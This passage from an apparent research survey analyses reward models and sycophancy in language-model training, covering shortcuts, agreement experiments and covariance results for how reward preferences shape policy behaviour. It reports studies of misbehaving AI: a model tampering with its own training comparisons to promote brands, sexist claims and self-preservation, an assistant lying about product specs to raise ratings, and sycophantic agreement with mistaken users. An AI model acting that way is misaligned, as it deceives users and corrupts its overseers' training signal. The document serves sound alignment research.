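All five reward models had their highest positive correlation with the style of Qwen2.5-7B, though none of them was built on it. The smallest Skywork model, for example, had a correlation of 0.37 with Qwen2.5-7B and −0.05 with its own base, Qwen3-0.6B. If the base model were responsible, each reward model should have favoured its own base's style. Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models pick up the styles of the language models that wrote their training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because the DeBERTa reward model has a correlation of 0.18 and dates from 2023, before Qwen2.5 existed. Perhaps Qwen2.5-7B gives relatively high probability to text that people tend to like.

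### Preferences that no rater had

In the Community Alignment dataset, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability won 34 percentage points less often. Movva and colleagues read the comparisons and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. The raters were penalising irrelevance. Hostility to the environment is an unlikely reason, since three quarters of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. But a reward model could fit their choices by penalising sustainability everywhere, even when the user had asked about it.

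Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, created a shortcut like this on purpose. They trained a language model to answer prompts containing "can you" with either good responses that mentioned "AI" or poor ones that didn't. The model then wrote four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst were paired as a comparison. Only the best response mentioned "AI" in 41% of comparisons, and only the worst did in 0.12%. When people did the ranking, the figures were 36% and 1.3%.

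When GPT-4.1 rated pairs with similar content, it chose the version without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. The reward model trained on its rankings scored the version with "AI" higher in 76.9% of such pairs, and by an average of 0.61 points across all of them. Inferring the rater's preference from this reward model would therefore have led to the opposite of the correct conclusion.

PPO training with this reward model then raised the share of responses mentioning "AI" from 19% to almost 100%. The same method also promoted brands, sexist claims and an AI's self-preservation. Hahm and colleagues call this alignment tampering, because the language model skews the comparisons that will be used to train it. This can happen without intent or awareness of training.

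Hahm and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown how often this happens by accident. Their language model had an artificially strong link between quality and the word "AI". But a weak link also raised the share from 11% to 33% under best-of-16, and the share did not rise when they removed the link. In another test, skewing 5% of the comparisons in an otherwise ordinary dataset was enough. This could happen naturally if a language model's most careful advice also tends to be its warmest. Raters who only want careful advice would then produce a reward model that favors warm responses.

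Ordinary datasets do contain shortcuts, though less dramatic ones. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for them by training the same small reward model on 25 random subsets of a dataset, so that each comparison was in the training data 20 times and absent five times. For each one they computed

$$M = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y^{+}\succ y^{-})\mid \text{in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(y^{+}\succ y^{-})\mid \text{held out}\big],$$

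where $y^{+}$ is the response that the rater preferred. A large $M$ means that the reward model gets the comparison right only if it has seen the answer, which often happens when the rules it has learned from other comparisons point the wrong way.

In PRISM, a major predictor of the reward models' performance was which of the 21 language models had written each response. The reward models had evidently learned to recognise the styles of the language models that raters usually favoured, and had to memorise the cases in which a usually unpopular one won. In Community Alignment, where one language model wrote every response, they instead memorised the choices of raters with at most a secondary education. Those raters came almost entirely from a second round of recruitment, and Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English or their topics that would explain the memorisation. In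 both datasets, the reward models also relied too much on length and compliance when judging unseen comparisons.

Sycophancy contributed little overall, but the reward models did markedly worse on held-out comparisons when only the preferred response adopted the user's framing without question. They had apparently not learned to predict that raters would prefer such responses, which is mildly reassuring about these two datasets. But the evidence is correlational and comes mainly from reward models with one billion parameters.

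A good benchmark score doesn't rule out shortcuts, because the benchmark may contain them too. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for surface features that predict which response is correct, without using any reward model. It found that length and formatting predicted the correct response in one category, markdown headers in another, and an instructional opening phrase in maths.

### Telling the origins apart

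Three tests would do much to identify where a preference came from. The table shows the result each test should give if a single origin is responsible.

| Test | Raters like the feature | Inherited from the base model | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same raters to compare responses that differ only in the feature | They choose the response with it | They need not favour it | They need not favour it |
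| Train on the same comparisons from a different base model | Preference remains | Preference changes | Preference mostly remains |
| Reverse the labels where the feature differs, keeping the base model | Preference changes | Preference mostly remains | Preference changes |

Asking the raters is the only one of these methods that distinguishes their tastes from a shortcut, and it exposed the shortcut in the "AI" experiment. It requires the original raters or people very like them. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favour jargon much more than people do, which suggests a shortcut, but they didn't ask the people who had labelled the training data. If raters turn out to be indifferent, a developer can add their verdicts to the training data as ties. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) selects ties by how much each one affects the reward model's reliance on the unwanted feature.

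Changing the base model reveals only preferences on which base models differ, and base models are all trained on much the same internet text. The three Skywork-V2 reward models share a training pipeline but have different bases, from two model families, and all three strongly prefer plain statements to hedged ones. This suggests that the preference comes either from the comparisons used in training or from a tendency to favor confident prose that Llama and Qwen share. An examiner could check whether the base models already give plain answers a higher probability before any preference training.

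Movva and colleagues applied the relabelling test to the preference against refusals in Chatbot Arena data. A reward model trained on the original data chose the right response in only 8.9% of RewardBench 2's safety questions, where chance is 25%. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 comparisons in which the refusal feature was strongest and trained again from the same base, Llama 3.2 3B. Accuracy rose to 46.2% with no significant loss elsewhere, so those comparisons had caused much of the problem. In them, raters had overwhelmingly chosen unsafe answers over appropriate refusals, which suggested that the reward model had learned the raters' actual preference rather than a shortcut.

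That experiment varied the labels on one base model, while Christian and colleagues varied the base model and kept the labels fixed. Varying both in one experiment would show how much each contributes to the preference for agreement, and whether some base models need more contrary evidence than others before the preference disappears. The reward models in both studies had about three billion parameters or fewer, so this should take fairly little compute.

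## Whether rewarding agreement means rewarding approval

A reward model may learn from raters' choices to score a response higher for agreeing with the user. This shows that training rewarded approval only if agreement pleases users more than it helps them, which is often false. For example, a yes both pleases and helps someone who asks whether 7 times 8 is 56.

### Four cases

The user can be right or wrong, and the response can agree or disagree.

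| | Response agrees | Response disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| User is right | Pleases the user and helps | Annoys the user and misleads |
| User is wrong | Pleases the user and misleads | Annoys the user and helps |

When the user is right, a reward for user approval and a reward for benefit give the same ranking of a response that agrees and one that disagrees, so we can tell the two rewards apart only when the user is wrong.

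Even the bottom row doesn't separate benefit from every kind of approval. A rater who knows that the café plan leaves out the rent would approve of a response that corrects the owner. If a reward model favours the correction, training may have rewarded either benefit or the approval of well-informed raters, which differ only where those raters make mistakes. If it favours agreement, that is evidence against training having rewarded benefit, but the examiner still has to work out whether the model favours agreement because training rewarded someone's approval.

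A simple model helps with this. Let $c$ be the reward model's lead for the correct answer over a wrong one when the user has suggested nothing, and let $a$ be the amount it adds to an answer for agreeing with the user. The lead of the agreeing answer over the disagreeing one is then

$$a + c \ \text{ if the user is right}, \qquad a - c \ \text{ if the user is wrong}.$$

If an examiner measures leads of 3 and −1, then $a = 1$ and $c = 2$. This reward model favours correcting mistaken users but still gives a bonus for agreement, and that bonus would outweigh $c$ on harder questions where $c$ is below 1. An examiner who tested only users who were right would measure the lead of 3 but could not tell how much of it came from agreement.

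### The agreement experiment

Fein and colleagues tested both rows of the table on their five reward models, using the same four question-answering benchmarks as for hedging. They added a sentence with the user's suggested answer to each question, sometimes correct and sometimes wrong, and recorded how often the reward model favored the suggested answer. Favoring a wrong suggestion is called regressive agreement, and favoring a correct one is called progressive agreement.

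They kept only the questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user hadn't suggested an answer. Without this filter, the model might reward agreement with a mistaken user only because it couldn't identify the correct answer.

| Reward model | Agrees with a user who is wrong | Agrees with a user who is right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
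| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

The four newer models favor agreement with the user far more often when the user is right than when the user is wrong, so they reward more than agreement. DeBERTa favors agreement about equally often in both cases. But even the best model favors agreement with a mistaken user on almost a quarter of the questions it gets right when the prompt includes no user opinion.

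Every figure in the right-hand column would be 100% if the user's sentence had no effect, because of the filter, and a bonus for agreement should only help the correct answer. Yet Skywork-V2 Llama 8B switched away from the correct answer on 10.7% of questions after the user endorsed it. Adding a sentence to the prompt evidently changes the scores in ways unrelated to agreement, and some of the regressive agreement may come from the same kind of instability. An examiner could estimate how much by adding a sentence of similar length that suggests no answer.

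The rates also vary by subject. Four of the five models favoured a mistaken user's answer most often on grade-school maths. Skywork-V2 Llama 8B did so on 51.0% of the maths questions but only 11.7% of the trivia questions in PlausibleQA. Perhaps when answers come without working, reward models score the correct one above the wrong one by a smaller margin in maths than in other subjects.

### When deferring to the user makes sense

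A user's suggestion is evidence about both the correct answer and what would please the user. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the user suggests one. Users are right 80% of the time, but a judge's own reading of the question gives the other answer a 70% chance. If the user and the judge make mistakes independently, the odds that the user is right are $0.8 \times 0.3$ to $0.2 \times 0.7$, a probability of about 63%. A judge who cared only about benefit should therefore side with the user. If the judge were 95% sure of the other answer, the probability that the user is right would fall to 17%, and the judge should correct them.

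Fein and colleagues' filter deals with only part of this. They exclude questions that the reward model gets wrong, since deferring to the user on those could be reasonable, but a reward model can rank the correct answer first while barely favouring it. Random guessing among four options would also pass the filter a quarter of the time. DeBERTa was no better than chance at telling correct maths solutions from wrong ones, so many of its maths questions may have passed by chance. A stricter test would keep only questions where the correct answer scores far above the others, and check whether regressive agreement disappears.

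The user also has little reason to want a particular answer to a benchmark question. Someone who writes "I think the answer is 12" would usually rather be corrected than agreed with if the answer is 14. The experiment is good evidence that reward models favour agreement even where it harms the user, but it doesn't show whether that agreement would please anyone.

### Why removing the agreement direction cut both kinds

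Fein and colleagues tried to remove the bias with null-space projection, using a probe that separates answers matching the user's suggestion from answers that don't. This significantly reduced regressive agreement in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. In all 12, it also reduced how often a correct suggestion from the user rescued the reward model on a question that it got wrong by itself. (This is a different measure from the right-hand column above, which covers only questions the model got right.)

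On BigBench, a varied set of reasoning tasks, the rate at which Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B sided with mistaken users (regressive agreement) fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, but its rescue rate also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. AllenAI's model got worse on both measures in maths, with regressive agreement rising from 75.6% to 88.7% and the rescue rate falling from 96.3% to 27.6%.

The simple model predicts most of this. On a question that the reward model gets right, $c$ is positive, and it sides with a mistaken user whenever $a > c$. On a question that it gets wrong, $c$ is negative, and a correct suggestion rescues it whenever $a > |c|$. Both depend on whether the bonus for agreement is larger than the reward model's own lead, so shrinking the bonus reduces both. (The increase in regressive agreement in AllenAI's model doesn't fit, and suggests that the direction carried other information too.)

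The correction would have to be larger when the user is wrong to avoid the trade-off, which requires information in the activations about whether the user is right. Fein and colleagues looked for this information by training a linear classifier to tell regressive from progressive agreement. Its AUC was between 0.49 and 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. For length and hedging, the same method scored between 0.81 and 1.00. Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B, which had the least regressive agreement, scored highest on agreement, and DeBERTa, which had the most, scored lowest.

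The reward model could still have a separate approval criterion, even though it seems to have no distinct internal feature for harmful agreement. Agreeing with a user pleases them whether they are right or wrong, so a feature for approval would be active in both cases. A habit of deferring to users as a source of evidence would produce the same pattern. The failed correction shows that harmful agreement is hard to remove separately with a linear edit to the final layer, but it can't show why the reward model favours agreement.

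### An earlier attempt with a penalty

An earlier experiment had seemed more successful. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe on a middle layer of a reward model and subtracted its output from the score:

$$\hat r = r - \lambda S,$$

where $S$ is the probe's sycophancy score. They chose $\lambda$ so that the penalty varied about three quarters as much as the original score did across responses to the same prompt.

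A probe trained only on statements of opinion learned to flag any agreement, so it would have penalised a response for agreeing that the earth is round. The researchers therefore added questions with known answers and labelled a response sycophantic only if both the user and the response were wrong. They labelled a response that contradicted a correct user "just wrong".

To test the penalty, they had a language model comment on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. They used best-of-N with N up to 32, and GPT-4 judged how much the user's opinion affected how positive the comments were. As N increased, this effect grew with the original score from UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, but shrank with the penalised score.

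This does not contradict the later result, because a poem has no correct verdict, so the test could not show whether the penalty also made the reward model less willing to agree with users who were right. The probe's training data also contrasted comments that matched the user's opinion with more neutral ones, so the penalty may have worked partly by favouring neutral comments on every poem. The probe classified 94% of held-out examples correctly, but only about a quarter of its examples were questions with known answers. Much of that accuracy could therefore have come from detecting agreement.

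### Approval by construction

One could object that these tests are unnecessary because comparisons record only which response a rater preferred, so every reward model trained on them rewards approval by construction. Shapira and colleagues give this some support by contrasting a reward that checks correctness directly, such as unit tests for code, with one learned from comparisons. If the direct check favours bad outputs, somebody specified it badly. The learned reward is meant to reflect what raters prefer, so it should favour agreement if they do.

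The objection is correct if approval means the rater's verdict, but that verdict can be a judgment about what benefits the owner. If a rater is told to choose the response that would serve the owner better, and notices the missing rent, training on that choice rewards both the rater's approval and the owner's benefit. It matters to the owner whether training could instead have rewarded the response that she, or a rater who missed the rent, would have approved of.

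In Papadatos and Freedman's poem test, Starling-RM, a reward model trained entirely on an AI system's comparisons, did not favour agreement. Selecting comments by its unmodified score made the user's opinion matter less as N increased. They suggest that AI raters may lack the human bias, though they note that this AI system was itself prone to sycophancy. They also suggest that Starling-RM, with 7 billion parameters, may have been too small to learn the preference. The test covers only 100 poems, but it shows that training a reward model on comparisons does not always teach it to reward pleasing the user.

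### Ratings before and after the consequences

Raters who sincerely try to judge benefit can still be misled by the response they are judging. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe this as a difference between foresight and hindsight. In simplified notation, let $s$ be the facts that decide how things turn out, such as the café's rent, and let $U(s,y)$ be how well the user fares after acting on response $y$. Then

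$$V_{\text{foresight}}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b_y}\big[U(s,y)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p}\big[U(s,y)\big].$$

Here $b_y$ is what the rater believes after reading $y$, and $p$ is an estimate of the facts that doesn't depend on $y$. A policy can raise the first value by giving better advice or by making the rater more optimistic, but optimism alone doesn't raise the second.

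The researchers tested this with a shopping assistant that could see product details hidden from the customer. A customer might need 8K resolution, for example, and have to ask which of three televisions had it. Buying a product that didn't meet the customer's requirement gave a true utility of −1, and buying nothing gave 0. A suitable product gave up to 1, depending on whether a cheaper one would also have met the requirement. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer and supplied the comparisons for training.

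When this simulated customer judged each conversation before learning the outcome, PPO training raised Llama 2 7B's average satisfaction rating to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. In one example, the assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When the simulated customer instead learned whether the product met the requirement before judging, training raised true utility to 0.18.

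Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with two versions of Llama 3 8B, one trained on each kind of feedback. Participants decided what to buy and then rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something next learned whether it met the requirement, and they could return it. Everyone then rated the assistant again.

| Feedback used in training | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
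|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people approved of the two assistants almost equally, although one served them much worse. Both assistants had learned from comparisons, so training on comparisons does not by itself determine whether an assistant is trained toward approval or benefit. That depends on what the rater knows when she judges. The rating people gave after the outcome is still a form of approval, but it tracked benefit much more closely.

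The study is limited evidence about reward models. The two assistants in the human test used direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The PPO experiments did train reward models, but the researchers did not examine them for reliance on particular features. Simulated customers supplied the training feedback, and the participants were not spending their own money. The study also concerns false claims about products more than agreement with users. A separate benchmark measured how much a model's answers shift with the user's stated preferences. The score rose from 0.685 to 0.700 after training on immediate feedback and fell to 0.667 after training with hindsight. Both changes are in the expected direction but small.

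### What comparisons leave undetermined

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt determine a reward model's scores only up to a constant for that prompt. The user's claim is part of the prompt, so an examiner can't meaningfully compare the score for agreeing with a user who is right to the score for agreeing with one who is wrong. She can only subtract the score for disagreeing from the score for agreeing on each prompt, then compare the differences.

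A more serious problem is that different criteria can produce the same comparisons. If every user in the training data is right, a reward for correctness and a reward for agreement make identical predictions, and any mixture with the same total $a + c$ fits equally well. Lamparth and colleagues, citing Skalse and colleagues and Siththaranjan and colleagues, point out that collecting more comparisons doesn't remove this kind of ambiguity. The comparisons may then be unable to distinguish a feature related to quality from an unrelated one.

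Facts about the raters that the data do not record, known as hidden context, create the same ambiguity. Suppose every rater in one office wants to help the café owner, but 60% don't notice that rent is left out and choose the praise. In another office, every rater notices the omission, but 60% choose the praise because it is nicer to read. Both offices produce the same data, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to either scores the praise $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ points above the criticism. Adding more raters from each office would make that figure more precise but would not distinguish the two explanations.

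If a plan stated the rent in bold type, raters in the first office would now choose the criticism, while many in the second would still choose the praise. More data therefore helps if it includes comparisons where the two criteria lead to different choices. The training data don't determine how a reward model trained without such comparisons will generalise to them, but an examiner can test this.

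### A test set that would separate the targets

The four cases assume that agreement pleases the user. A better test set would also include users who fear that their claim is true. A café owner who writes "I'm worried that we'll lose money this year" would welcome a response that disagrees. If she is right, agreeing with her is helpful but unwelcome. The table shows which response each criterion favours.

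| The user's claim | Reward for user approval | Reward for benefit | Reward for agreement itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, and the user hopes so | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| False, and the user hopes so | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| True, and the user fears so | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
| False, and the user fears so | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |

Each criterion has its own pattern, so the set can also measure a mixture. Let $t$ be 1 if the claim is true and −1 if it is false, and let $h$ be 1 if the user hopes it is true and −1 if they fear it. The lead of agreeing over disagreeing is then roughly

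$$a + c\,t + u\,h,$$

where $u$ is the weight on pleasing the user. Leads of 4, 0, 2 and −2 in the four rows would give $a = 1$, $c = 2$ and $u = 1$. With four measurements and three unknowns, the examiner can also check whether the contributions really add up in this way.

The responses should be equally polite and long, and their wording should stay the same whether the user hopes or fears that a claim is true. The set needs claims whose truth someone has established independently, such as cost estimates for business plans with known costs or answers to questions with answer keys. The errors should range from obvious to subtle, because a reward model that favors agreement only when it is uncertain will score corrections of obvious errors above agreement, while one that rewards pleasing the user may not.

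Another set of prompts would attribute the same claim to someone else, such as the owner's accountant, without stating the owner's hopes. If the reward model favours the accountant's claim as strongly as it did the owner's, it is probably treating any stated claim as evidence. If it favours the claim only when it is the user's own, that explanation becomes less likely.

To distinguish what raters approve of from what is beneficial, the examiner needs human judgments as well as the reward model's scores. One group of raters would judge each pair of responses as it stands, and another would judge it after learning the outcome, as in the shopping study. The pairs on which the groups disagree are the informative ones. They should include some where the harsher response is worse, such as needless criticism of a sound plan, so that a reward model can't do well by always favouring criticism.

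The examiner should also try the test set on reward models whose training she controls. She could train two from the same base model on the same pairs of responses, one with verdicts given before the outcome and the other with verdicts given after it. Neither should be trained on the test pairs. The first should side with the uninformed raters more often than the second. If the test set doesn't show this difference, its results for a reward model of unknown origin would mean little.

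## How a reward model's preference becomes the policy's behaviour

A reward model can score agreement a full point higher than disagreement, yet the policy trained on it may agree only slightly more often than before. The size of the change depends on how often the policy agreed before training and how strongly training optimises the score. Shapira and colleagues derived the exact relationship for an ideal training run.

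### The covariance result

Take a single prompt in which the user claims something false. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if a response agrees with the claim and 0 if it doesn't, so that the average of $g$ is how often a policy agrees. Because the ideal policy reweights the reference policy's responses by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, its rate of agreement is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[g\,e^{r/\beta}\big]}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

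Now subtract the reference policy's own rate of agreement and put everything over $Z$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[g\,e^{r/\beta}\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g]\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}{Z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z}.$$

The last step applies the definition of covariance. The same derivation works for any other bounded measure of a response, such as how confident it sounds. Shapira and colleagues average the result over prompts that contain false claims to get the overall change in sycophancy.

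Everything on the right-hand side concerns the reference policy's responses, so an examiner could in principle predict the change in behaviour before anyone trains a policy.

The covariance can have either sign, so the change can also be a decrease, although the paper's title, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, could suggest that it is always an increase. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) correctly describes the direction of the change as depending on bias in the comparisons.

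### Why the starting rate matters

Let $p$ be the share of the reference policy's responses that agree. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ among those responses and $m_0$ its average among the rest. The covariance formula becomes

$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}, \qquad Z = p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0 .$$

An equivalent statement is that training multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$.

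Suppose every response that agrees with the false claim scores 1, every other response scores 0, and $\beta = 1$. Then $m_1 = e$ and $m_0 = 1$. If the reference policy agrees 30% of the time, the trained policy agrees 54% of the time, as with praise in the earlier business-plan example. If the rate starts at 1%, it rises only to 2.7%. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by 2.72 in both cases, but users would notice the large change in the first case and probably not the change in the second.

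| Optimisation | Agreement, starting from 30% | Agreement, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Training, $\beta = 1$ | 54% | 2.7% |
| Training, $\beta = 0.5$ | 76% | 6.9% |
| Training, $\beta = 0.1$ | almost 100% | over 99% |
| Best-of-4 | 76% | 3.9% |
| Best-of-64 | almost 100% | 47% |

A low starting rate therefore protects a policy only while optimisation is fairly weak.

For best-of-N, Shapira and colleagues replace the exponentiated score with a power of the response's rank. If $U(y)$ is the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than $y$, the change in agreement is

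$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(g,\,U^{N-1}\big).$$

The proof assumes that no two responses tie for the highest score. In the example, ties make no difference, because tied responses either all agree or all disagree.

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. If agreement added 0.01 points instead of 1, training with $\beta = 1$ would raise the 30% rate to just 30.2%, while best-of-4 would still raise it to 76%. In practice, other differences between responses would usually outweigh 0.01 points, but a small, consistent preference can affect best-of-N more than its size suggests.

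### Weak optimisation and mean scores

When $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the formula simplifies to

$$\text{change in agreement} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(g,r)}{\beta} = \frac{p(1-p)\,(\bar r_1-\bar r_0)}{\beta},$$

where $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ are the average scores of agreeing and other responses. With $\beta = 10$, the approximation takes the 30% rate to 32.1%, which matches the exact answer to that precision. With $\beta = 1$, it gives 51% instead of 54%.

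The difference $\bar r_1-\bar r_0$ is the reward model's correlational reliance on agreement, measured on the reference policy's responses. Correlational reliance can therefore help predict behaviour, even though it is a poor guide to the training target.

### Where the starting rate comes from

The reference policy is usually a model that has been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate example responses. Its starting rate therefore depends on both pretraining and SFT.

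*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar et al., 2026) measured two kinds of sycophancy in 13 checkpoints from five lineages of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The first, deferring to a claim in the question such as "I think the answer is B", appeared in every base model. The second was dropping a correct answer when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The base models that could be tested mostly kept their answers, but every post-trained model dropped correct answers more often than its base model. In the Tülu 3 models, the SFT checkpoint did so most often, and preference training then lowered the rate.

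Results from other models fit this pattern, with exceptions. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) finds that SFT generally brings the largest single increase in sycophancy. SmolLM3's sycophancy rate on SycEval, a test with mathematical and medical questions, rose from 24.5% to 53.4% during SFT. Preference training then lowered the rate for SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 but raised it by 3.3 percentage points for OLMo 3. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) covers more models and finds that deference to stated opinions mostly develops during SFT, but in a few cases during preference training or later reinforcement learning.

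An examiner can't use such figures as $p$ in the formula, because they are shares of questions, while $p$ is the probability of agreement on one prompt. If a model always agrees on half the questions and never on the other half, its overall rate is 50%, but $p(1-p)$ is zero on every question, so the reward has no variation to amplify. Yao and colleagues found something close to this on multiple-choice questions, where the released models typically gave their preferred answer a probability of 0.89 or more. Open-ended advice, such as comments on a café plan, probably leaves more room for the policy to change.

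### When rare high scores reverse the prediction

When optimisation is strong, average scores can wrongly predict how the policy will change. Suppose a reward model gives a score of 1 to every comment that agrees with a café owner. It gives 0 to 95% of the comments that correct her, and 4 to the 5% that include a complete revised budget. Corrections then average only 0.2, so the mean scores predict more agreement, but strong optimisation could instead lead the policy to produce the corrections that score 4.

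| Optimisation | Agreement, starting from 30% |
|---|---|
| Training, $\beta = 2$ | 35% |
| Training, $\beta = 1$ | 24% |
| Training, $\beta = 0.5$ | 2% |
| Best-of-4 | 67% |
| Best-of-64 | 10% |

The prediction holds at $\beta = 2$ and fails at $\beta = 1$. A revised budget's three-point lead in reward over the agreeing comments multiplies its odds relative to them by 4.5 when $\beta = 2$, by 20 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 400 when $\beta = 0.5$. As $\beta$ falls, the rare revised budgets eventually replace all other responses. Best-of-N also reverses as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a revised budget.

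Conversely, a reward model might score corrections higher on average but give a very high score to one rare style of agreement, which a strongly optimised policy would then adopt. An examiner could easily miss such a rare style. In the example above, the revised budgets make up 3.5% of all the reference policy's comments, so a sample of 20 has about an even chance of containing none.

### From raters' choices to the gap in scores

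Shapira and colleagues next ask when comparisons produce a reward model that scores agreement higher on average. Only comparisons between an agreeing response $y_1$ and a correcting response $y_0$ bear directly on this. For each such pair, take the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing response, then average:

$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right].$$

If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, each log-odds equals a difference in scores. $B$ then equals $\bar r_1-\bar r_0$, so the reward favours agreement on average if and only if $B$ is positive.

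Raters can choose agreement most of the time even when its mean score is lower than a correction's. Suppose four in five agreeing comments on the café plan are friendly and beat a correction 65% of the time, while the fifth is grovelling and beats a correction only 2% of the time. Agreement wins 52% of the comparisons overall, but its average log-odds of winning are −0.28 because the grovelling comments lose so heavily. Based on mean scores, we would therefore expect training to reduce agreement.

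At $\beta = 1$ that prediction is wrong too. Under the exact formula, agreement rises from 30% to 39%, because the policy stops writing grovelling comments and writes more friendly ones. Agreement falls only when $\beta$ is above about 4.7. $B$ is therefore a guide to the effects of very weak optimisation, and an examiner who knows the actual $\beta$ should use the exponentiated scores instead.

Real preferences also don't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Shapira and colleagues show that the gap in mean scores is still positive if $B$ is larger than

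$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the average error in the reward model's predicted choices, and both the true and the predicted probabilities stay between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. With an average error of three percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, $B$ would have to exceed 0.33, which corresponds to raters choosing the agreeing response about 58% of the time. Below that threshold the sign can flip. The paper constructs a case with four responses and inconsistent preferences in which $B$ is 0.316 and the fitted reward nevertheless scores agreement slightly lower.

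Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement with a false claim. Raters may find agreement more supportive even if they don't believe the claim, or they may share the user's mistake. The second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, so Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that such feedback produces more sycophantic policies than feedback from independent raters. The thumbs ratings in OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4o update were feedback of this kind, but OpenAI changed several things at once, so the effect of the ratings is hard to isolate.

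Comparisons can also increase sycophancy without visibly favouring it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) studies OLMo 3, which becomes more sycophantic during direct preference optimisation (DPO). According to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), most of the preferred responses came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B. Researchers found no apparent sycophantic signal in the data, but the stronger model is more than ten times as sycophantic as the weaker one. The researchers suspect that OLMo 3 learned the general difference between the two models.

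Two results in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* support that explanation. Training only on the preferred responses produced less than half the increase, and six other methods that learn from contrasts between responses produced at least as large an increase as DPO. If the explanation is right, the resulting reward could favour agreement on other prompts even if $B$ is near zero on the training comparisons.

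### Tests on three reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how common the gap is using questions from Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy test, which draws on trivia, common misconceptions and algebra. In some prompts the user suggests an answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure"), and in others the user challenges the assistant's first answer.

For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three open reward models trained on human comparisons then scored the responses: a DeBERTa model with about 0.4 billion parameters, an OpenLLaMA model with 3 billion, and Beaver, with 7 billion.

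Responses that agreed with the user scored higher on average than corrections for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, so the reward models favoured the correction on most prompts. The share favouring agreement was similar for all three models and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer.

The researchers next split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to a different language model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model after SFT. As N increased, the selected responses agreed more often on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and less often on the others, as the theory predicts. The gap measured on one model's responses therefore predicted how another's would shift. The test mainly concerns the direction of the change and doesn't establish how accurately the gap predicts its size on a single prompt.

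They also compared the Llama model with an existing PPO-trained version, which was more sycophantic. This is weaker support for the theory because that version's training did not use any of the reward models they had measured. A closer test would train a policy on a measured reward model and compare its behaviour on each prompt with the prediction.

The 30 to 40% figure is uncertain. The two instructions produce responses that differ in style as well as verdict, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment, so some of the gap may come from an encouraging tone. The formula accounts for such differences if they occur in the reference policy's own responses, but these responses were produced under special instructions. Some prompts are also poor examples of a false belief, such as one in which the user asks the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue.

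All three reward models are also fairly old and small. In Fein and colleagues' tests, newer reward models favoured agreement with mistaken users less often than a DeBERTa model did, so the share of prompts with a gap may be lower for newer models.

### The smallest penalty that prevents an increase

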